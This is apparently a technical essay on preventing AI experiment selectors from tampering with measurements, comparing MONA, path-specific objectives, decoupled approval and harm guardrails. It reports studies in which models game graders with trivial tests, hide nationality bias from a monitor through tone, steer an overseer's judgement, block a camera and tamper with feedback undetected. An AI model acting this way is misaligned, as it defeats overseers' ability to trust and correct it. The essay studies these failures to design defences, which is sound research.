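In the coding task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it wrote a test with a list already in order and code that returned its input unchanged. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the held-out tests. Both patterns come from ten runs.

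In the loan task, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the constructed data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored above that limit and almost never triggered the monitor, because it described applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone. Swapping the nationality on the applications greatly reduced its performance. With MONA, the model scored close to the limit, and the swap had no effect. Each method had five runs.

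The monitor did not cause the model to hide nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid it. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but an agent with a long horizon blocks the camera and then pushes in both boxes. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent behaved as intended. Blocking became more common as the horizon grew. Noisy approval made the agent less reliable at short horizons, although some intermediate horizons still gave good performance without blocking. With no approval, the agent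 could not complete the task without a longer horizon, much as a greedy selector without approval never calibrates.

Those intermediate horizons come from a variant that counts rewards from the next few steps in full and then adds approval. Unlike discounting, it gives rewards past the horizon no direct weight, but it leaves paths to rewards within the horizon open. A longer horizon can also reduce the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects a total of 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91.

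### Attempts to reproduce and extend MONA

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published comparison of ordinary training and MONA against the original team's released data. In those data, after ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This check confirms the reported numbers but did not involve an independent training run.

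Heath also replaced the exact approval with classifiers trained to recognise intended and undesired behaviour. The best run never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. His runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. An agent that rarely manages the intended behaviour is also unlikely to manage blocking the camera, so the absence of blocking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

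How the overseer forms the judgement also matters. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading each summary. The trained model learned to steer the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected decisions. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, regardless of its real consequences.

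Heath raises a similar problem for automated science. An overseer who approves experiments by their statistical significance recreates the pressure towards false findings, but if the overseer checks only that an experiment followed a registered plan, the system may be too restricted to discover anything.

### Approving a calibration

In a laboratory, the immediate reward would be the expected information gain of the present experiment, and a human overseer would add an estimate of the step's later value. A calibration gains 0 bits now. If the overseer correctly estimates its later value at 0.714 bits, it beats an ordinary reading, which gains 0.278 bits now and leaves 0.182 for the next reading, a total of 0.460. The overseer could undervalue the calibration by about a third before the selector chose wrongly.

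Through approval, an overseer can also distinguish between steps that have the same information score. In the permission example, chasing a supplier for a spare part and persuading a supervisor both had an expected gain of 0.642 bits. If the overseer credits the first with its full value and the second with nothing, the selector chases the supplier but takes an ordinary reading instead of persuading the supervisor.

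The effect of removing later experiments from the score depends on what the laboratory asks its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward expected under the best long-term policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original long-term reward. For an experiment selector, an overseer who only forecasts bits of information would value persuasion at 0.642 bits and recreate the campaign-level selector. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that pushed in only one box, so it excluded the unwanted strategy. A laboratory's overseer must likewise withhold credit for information obtained by unacceptable means.

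The same caution applies to expert forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in a prediction market could notice a hidden strategy and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why. They expect it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful a step would be if the system carried on, without seeing what the system does next.

### The new incentive on the overseer

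With approval added, the graph for the first decision contains these paths:

- first decision → present apparatus → first result → first register → first gain
- first decision → proposal → overseer's judgement → approval
- past record → overseer's judgement
- first decision → carry-over → second result → second register

The proposal is the description of the experiment that the overseer reads. The first gain and the approval are the two utility nodes. The carry-over path still leads to neither utility node, but the path through the proposal ends at the approval, so the graph admits a control incentive on the overseer's judgement. The overseer should judge the step before the experiment runs, because judging it afterwards adds an arrow from the first result to the judgement, which creates another path by which impressive results can win approval.

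Suppose the selector writes its own proposals, and one of them describes a useless routine as a calibration that will cut the error rate to 5%. If the overseer believes this description, the routine scores 0.714 bits and an ordinary reading scores 0.461. The selector then runs the routine, and the laboratory gets only the 0.278 bits from its second step, instead of the 0.461 bits it would have got from two readings.

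After the routine fails, the overseer can mark down similar proposals. This does not deter the selector, because later approvals are outside its score. For the same reason, it has no incentive to build trust now and exploit it later. A laboratory could reduce the problem by having someone else describe each design, so that the selector does not control the argument for it. Farquhar and colleagues let systems explain their actions before the overseer judges them, but acknowledge that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

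They argue that undesired behaviour within a single step is often easier to detect and prevent than a strategy spread over many steps. To address the remaining incentive, they recommend that designers limit each step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately, and combine MONA with other methods of improving oversight. A month-long laboratory protocol is therefore too large a step if nobody can check what it does to the supervisor along the way.

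That argument does not rule out deceiving the overseer in one step, and MONA does not guarantee that a system won't carry out longer strategies. A system might complete one by accident if every step looked good. It might also have goals that its training did not reward. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who in 2020 questioned the value of short-sighted training because a system could learn to plan internally even when its training does not reward planning.

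MONA also gives up good strategies that overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that it could have produced Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that first looked like a blunder to top players and later proved brilliant. They presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of 2025.

In the Cheat bandit, an overseer who did not know the right order of arms would have no reason to approve the first pull. Murjani and Patel's procedure could help by identifying the experiment that would distinguish two candidate models and the number of steps needed to reach it. It runs in time proportional to the number of combined states. An overseer could use the result to see why to approve a step worth 0 bits. But the procedure needs both models written out in advance and handles only a finite set of possible observations.

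## Removing the gain from altering the measurement or the target

Even if later experiments don't count towards the score, a selector can still raise its score within the present experiment by changing the apparatus, picking designs that the register misreads, or changing the target itself. A laboratory can remove these gains by changing which effects of a design the score counts.

### Path-specific objectives

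A path-specific objective counts the effect of a decision along some causal paths and ignores it along others. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes such objectives for "delicate" parts of the world, which deliberate action can easily harm and for which a good reward is hard to write. A reward may be hard to write because there is no agreed ranking of the possible states, as with political opinions. It may also be impossible to enforce, because if an agent can alter the program that computes its reward, the altered program may no longer punish the alteration. In the laboratory, the volunteer's state of mind resembles the political opinions, and the belief register resembles the reward program.

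Write d for the decision under evaluation, d₀ for a default decision and Z for the delicate state. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out Z(d₀), the delicate state that would have followed the default decision.
2. Work out everything else as it would follow from d, but give the value Z(d₀) to every variable that depends on the delicate state.
3. Take the resulting score, U(d, Z(d₀)).

An ordinary objective uses U(d, Z(d)) instead. Strictly, the path-specific effect is the difference U(d, Z(d₀)) − U(d₀, Z(d₀)), but the second term is the same for every d, so it does not affect the choice. An agent that maximises the path-specific effect behaves like an ordinary agent in a graph with no path from the decision to Z. The path criterion therefore rules out a control incentive on Z.

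In the paper's first example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person stayed in place, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent updates the assumed position and takes the short way. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested this with an agent that acted at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushed the person by accident. Its average return was 1.43, compared with 1 for an agent that made no random moves.

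### The apparatus in its default state

For an experiment selector, the natural choice of Z is the apparatus state. Let A(ξ) be the state that design ξ would produce, and let ξ₀ be a default design, such as an ordinary reading with no preparation. The score becomes

G(ξ) = I(θ; y | ξ, apparatus in state A(ξ₀)).

This application is new, and its diagram needs two copies of the measurement, one real and one imagined:

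- decision → real apparatus → real result → belief register
- default apparatus → imagined result → imagined register → score
- decision → imagined result
- decision → imagined register

The target affects both results, and the past record affects both registers, as before. The real apparatus, the real result and the belief register no longer lie on any path to the score, so the graph admits no control incentive on them. The choice of what to measure still affects the score through the imagined result, so the selector has a reason to choose informative measurements.

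The imagined register must also use the default apparatus's error rate. Otherwise, a design could still raise its score by changing the assumed error rate, as the failed recalibration did. The laboratory can avoid this by computing the score with the register's settings from before the experiment. Similarly, a reinforcement learning agent can evaluate future states with a frozen copy of its reward function. The belief register itself should keep using the best estimate of the real error rate, because the laboratory draws its conclusions from that register.

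With both parts fixed, several designs from the earlier examples score as follows, starting from a probability of 1/2:

| Design | True information | Score with the apparatus fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reading, 20% error | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Recalibrate to 5% error, then read | 0.714 | 0.278 |
| Coerce the volunteer, 5% error | 0.714 | 0.278 |
| Force the instrument to print "1" | 0 | 0.278 |
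| Measure a more telling quantity, 10% error | 0.531 | 0.531 |

Coercion and forgery now tie with an ordinary reading instead of beating it. A selector that breaks ties at random could still force the instrument and learn nothing. A small penalty for every command beyond the default would break the tie in favour of the ordinary reading.

### Choosing the default

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe three ways to set the default state. A policy baseline simulates what would happen under a trusted policy. A state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate state usually changes. With a fixed state, the designers assume that the delicate state stays as it is. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt regard the policy baseline as the most principled, if the designers can simulate the system well enough.

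The choice between a fixed state and a policy baseline can change which experiment the selector picks. Suppose the usual instrument had an error rate of 20% at its last inspection but drifts to 30% by the time of the experiment, whatever the selector does. A second instrument has a steady error rate of 25% and scores 0.189 bits. If the state is fixed at the last inspection, the usual instrument scores 0.278 bits and the selector picks it. With a policy baseline that includes the drift, the usual instrument scores only 0.119 bits, so the selector correctly picks the second one.

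With any method, the control incentive returns if the default state depends on anything downstream of the decision. Suppose a campaign-level selector is scored on two experiments, and the laboratory resets the default state to the current state before the second. Coercing the volunteer in the first experiment would then raise the score of the second. To prevent this, the laboratory must use a default state from before the first decision for both experiments.

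For a single experiment, the laboratory can estimate the fixed-apparatus score directly. A technician prepares the apparatus in the default way and then carries out only the design's measurement part. This works if the design separates cleanly into preparation and measurement.

Over several steps, real experiments cannot in general reveal a path-specific effect when the decision affects a variable that influences the score through both a path the designer keeps and one the designer cuts. In a campaign, the first result can be such a variable, because it informs the choice of the second design and may also persuade a funder to continue. To cut the path through the funder, the designer must calculate the score that would follow if the selector responded to the actual first result and the funder responded to the default one, but no real campaign produces both results.

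A simulation can supply a default state. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI systems in simulated copies of real laboratories, reports a median error of 2.47% in predicting recorded readings that the simulation had not been shown, even outside the recorded conditions. The simulation's replies deviated from the real record 2% of the time, compared with 41% for a language model that had only a description of the task. The simulation also blocked all nine attempts to exploit it, which matters because a selector could otherwise learn to favour designs that the simulator overrates. These results concern laboratory readings, and a default state for a volunteer or a funder would require a simulation of how people respond.

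### The cost to honest preparation

Calculating the reward with the apparatus's error rate fixed at 20% also removes the incentive for honest recalibration. The selector's reward is 0.278 bits whether or not it recalibrates, so with the small penalty for extra commands, it never does. The laboratory therefore loses the 0.436 bits of real information that recalibration would add.

The laboratory can recover some of this with a finer diagram that divides the apparatus into the instrument and the volunteer, and fixes only the volunteer. If the selector plans with a correct model of the instrument, recalibration scores 0.714 bits, a forced "1" scores 0, and coercion still scores no more than an ordinary reading. But the diagram doesn't distinguish between ways of improving the instrument, so taking a better sensor from the laboratory next door without asking would also score 0.714 bits.

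A laboratory could instead list the preparations it permits and measure in advance what each one achieves. A design that includes a listed recalibration would be scored at a 5% error rate, and any other change to the apparatus would not affect the score. The selector would receive the same credit whether or not a particular recalibration worked, so it would have no incentive to influence that outcome. It would be safer for a technician to carry out the listed preparations and check them on samples of known composition.

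The list cannot include an instrument that nobody has invented. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the invention of new experimental technology the most advanced form of experimental design, and argues that an open-ended AI scientist must eventually design and commission its own instruments. A selector scored with today's apparatus would get no credit for designing new ones. Someone would have to judge each proposed instrument separately, much as the overseer does in MONA, and the selector could then gain by influencing that judgement.

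### The trap in predicted scores

Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar change to their content recommender. They reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, rather than for actual clicks. The user's actual opinions then have no path to the score, so the recommender gains nothing by shifting them.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If the model's predictions include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, the recommender can again increase its reward by choosing posts that change those opinions. Everitt and colleagues mention one remedy, training the model on the clicks each post would get if it were offered individually.

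A laboratory that trains a network to predict information gain has the same problem. Suppose its records include interviews in which someone pressured the volunteer, and the network takes the full description of each design as input. It correctly learns that pressure reduces the error rate to 5%, so it predicts 0.714 bits for designs that include pressure. A diagram that shows only an arrow from the decision to the predicted gain has no path through the volunteer, but the selector still chooses coercion, just as it would if it were scored on the real gain.

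For a predictor to remove the gain from tampering, it has to meet a matching condition:

predicted gain of ξ = I(θ; y | ξ, apparatus in state A(ξ₀)), for every design ξ on the menu.

Two designs that take the same measurement but prepare the apparatus differently must get the same prediction, unless the preparation is on the permitted list. The laboratory can test this by adding unlisted preparations to a design and checking whether the prediction changes.

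Hiding the preparations from the network is not enough. Suppose pressure occurred in half of the interviews that lasted over two hours and in none of the shorter ones. The average error rate in the long interviews is then 12.5%, so the network may predict 0.456 bits for a long interview and 0.278 for a short one, even if length itself has no effect. The selector would choose long interviews because pressure was more common in them. Training the network only on interviews with the default preparation would avoid this problem.

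### Excluding tampering from the imagined experiment

The 2025 Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues makes two brief suggestions for experiments in the real world. One is to exclude "hacking" from the scope of the experiment. The other is to treat the AI's own computations as lying outside the imagined world in which the experiment takes place. In terms of the selector's diagram, they cut different arrows:

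| Suggestion | Arrows it cuts | What people must specify | A path it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude hacking | decision → apparatus state, for the excluded effects | which effects count as hacking | coercion, if nobody classed it as hacking |
| Put the AI's computations outside the world | decision → stored record; decision → register's settings | where the AI's computations end | decision → apparatus state → result |

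The second suggestion removes the gain from deleting old data or changing the assumed error rate, because no imagined experiment can alter the files or the software. But the instrument and the volunteer are still part of the imagined world, so coercion still yields 0.714 bits. The boundary between the apparatus and the AI can also be hard to draw. For example, it is unclear where the instrument's built-in software belongs if it corrects readings with a model that the AI trained.

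The proposal trains its information-gain estimator on simulated outcomes, so the exclusion has to apply during simulation. If the simulated volunteer becomes more accurate under pressure, the estimator will learn to give higher scores to experiments that pressure the volunteer, whatever rules the system applies afterwards.

It also matters whether the system models the exclusion by conditioning or by intervening. Suppose volunteers give wrong answers 20% of the time on average, most of them out of embarrassment, but a few calm ones err only 5% of the time. Being locked in a room upsets everyone except the calm volunteers. If the laboratory conditions on the volunteer being locked in and not becoming upset, the predictor can infer that the volunteer is one of the calm ones. It then predicts a 5% error rate, and the coercive design scores 0.714 bits again. An intervention instead sets the volunteer's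 state to its default and leaves the mixture of volunteers unchanged, so the error rate stays at 20% and the score at 0.278 bits.

Contradictory premises are a further problem because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, a hypothetical scenario with zero probability has undefined conditional probabilities, and any answer then satisfies the training objective. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues use interventions for a related purpose, to represent the effects of publishing the predictor's own answers. A laboratory could also use an intervention to represent the default apparatus.

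### Decoupled feedback

Another approach protects the evaluation of a design from the design's own effects. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) studies agents that learn from a supervisor's approval but can corrupt the approval signal. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

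Suppose a selector chooses between an ordinary reading, whose correct evaluation is 0.278, and a useless design that adds 1 to any evaluation given at that step. With ordinary feedback, the useless design receives 1 and the reading receives 0.278, so the selector learns to tamper. With decoupled feedback, if the selector carries out the useless design with probability p, queries about the reading receive 0.278 + p on average and queries about the useless design receive p. The reading's average evaluation is therefore 0.278 higher, however often the selector tampers.

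Uesato and colleagues proved a general version of this result for corruption that adds the same amount to every possible query, and then tested it in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

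| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback during training | 6% | 14.8 |

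Most of the improvement came with the change to approval, which the agents optimised one step at a time. Those agents tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to an apple but did not seek them out, much as a one-step selector takes a gain available within the present experiment. Decoupling reduced the tampering further. With policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, the rate matched that of an agent trained with secure feedback, which had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. The results are averages over only two training runs, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people.

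The detector recognised tampering almost perfectly in an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The proof does not cover an action that raises only its own evaluation. Suppose the useless design instead makes the evaluator give that design a 1 and leaves the evaluation of the reading unchanged. Queries about the useless design then receive an average evaluation of p, so the design overtakes the reading once the selector chooses it more than 27.8% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling could still work if such actions are rare enough during training.

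For a laboratory, decoupling has two further limits. First, somebody has to evaluate designs that nobody runs, so the feedback must be a forecast or a judgement, not a measured gain. Second, decoupling protects the evaluator from the selector but does not protect the volunteer, because an uncorrupted evaluator that forecasts only bits will still give coercion 0.714.

### A target fixed before the experiment

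When the selector can change the target, the laboratory can apply the path-specific method to the target too. In the earlier pill example, the selector could leave the patient's habit alone, have the patient toss a coin, or send a nurse. Fixing the patient's behaviour at what it would have been by default removes the gain from changing it.

Alternatively, the laboratory can redefine the target as the default behaviour itself, using the counterfactual construction of Armstrong and colleagues. The two methods sound alike but produce different scores. These are the figures for a patient who takes the pill with probability 0.9 and a blood test with a 20% error rate:

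| Design | Ordinary information gain | Behaviour fixed at its default | Target redefined as the default behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the habit alone | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Coin toss | 0.278 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Nurse | 0 | 0.105 | 0 |

Holding the behaviour fixed means the selector neither gains nor loses by interfering with it, because the imagined patient keeps the old habit under every design. Redefining the target penalises interference, so it does more to prevent the coin toss and the nurse.

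A simpler redefinition is to ask whether the patient took the pill yesterday. No decision made today can change the answer, and nobody has to work out what would have happened by default. However, the laboratory has to accept a different question, whose answer may be little help in predicting what the patient will do next month. The selector can also still gain by coercing the patient into reporting more accurately on yesterday, so the path through the apparatus needs a separate edit.

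### Indifference and side effects

The main objection to all these methods is that removing an incentive to change something does not prevent the change. If a selector gains nothing by altering an instrument, it also has no incentive to avoid breaking the instrument.

Scoring designs as if the apparatus stayed at its default removes the reward for tampering, but it also removes the reward for protecting the instrument. Suppose measuring the more informative quantity in the earlier table requires a high voltage, which damages the sensor before the reading is complete. The error rate is then 40% instead of 10%, and the reading provides only 0.029 bits. A one-step selector with an ordinary score and a correct model would predict the damage and take an ordinary reading for 0.278 bits. When the score assumes the apparatus stays at its default, the high-voltage design still scores 0.531 bits, so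 the selector chooses it.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt recognise this limitation. Their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Stability is hard to prove, and they describe it as an empirical matter of degree. An instrument may be stable under the current experiment designs but not under a high-voltage design added later.

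Their second experiment, in which stability doesn't hold, uses the simulated recommender from Krueger and colleagues, where users become more interested in whatever they see. They kept the outer loop that copies the best recommenders, but calculated its comparison score as if users' preferences had followed a default course. Over 100 runs, all three kinds of default reduced the change in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still changed, and even a recommender that chose topics at random changed them somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing people the same topics.

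Limits on side effects therefore have to come from somewhere else. One option is a penalty for changing the real apparatus. In the high-voltage example, the penalty must exceed 0.253 bits to make the ordinary reading the better choice. A charge of 0.01 to 0.02 bits for each percentage point of change in the error rate would be enough, and would still leave a listed recalibration worthwhile. However, the penalty creates a new path:

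decision → real apparatus → penalty → score.

The graph again admits a control incentive on the real apparatus. Usually the selector would respond by leaving the apparatus alone, but it could also gain by hiding damage from whatever measures the change. If the penalty compares the apparatus with a fixed starting state, the selector could also gain by preventing a technician from repairing the apparatus.

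A separate check that blocks harmful designs before the selector compares them avoids this path, as long as the check's verdicts do not also become part of the score. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe in 2026 works in roughly this way. It blocks an action if the action raises the predicted log-odds of a specified harm, compared with doing nothing, by more than a set threshold. Suppose the sensor has a 1% chance of breaking if left alone and a 10% chance under some design. The increase is

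ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.01/0.99) = 2.40,

so a threshold of 2 would block the design. The check depends on accurate predictions and covers only the harms that someone has specified. A guardrail that considers only damage to the sensor would still let the selector lock the volunteer in a room.
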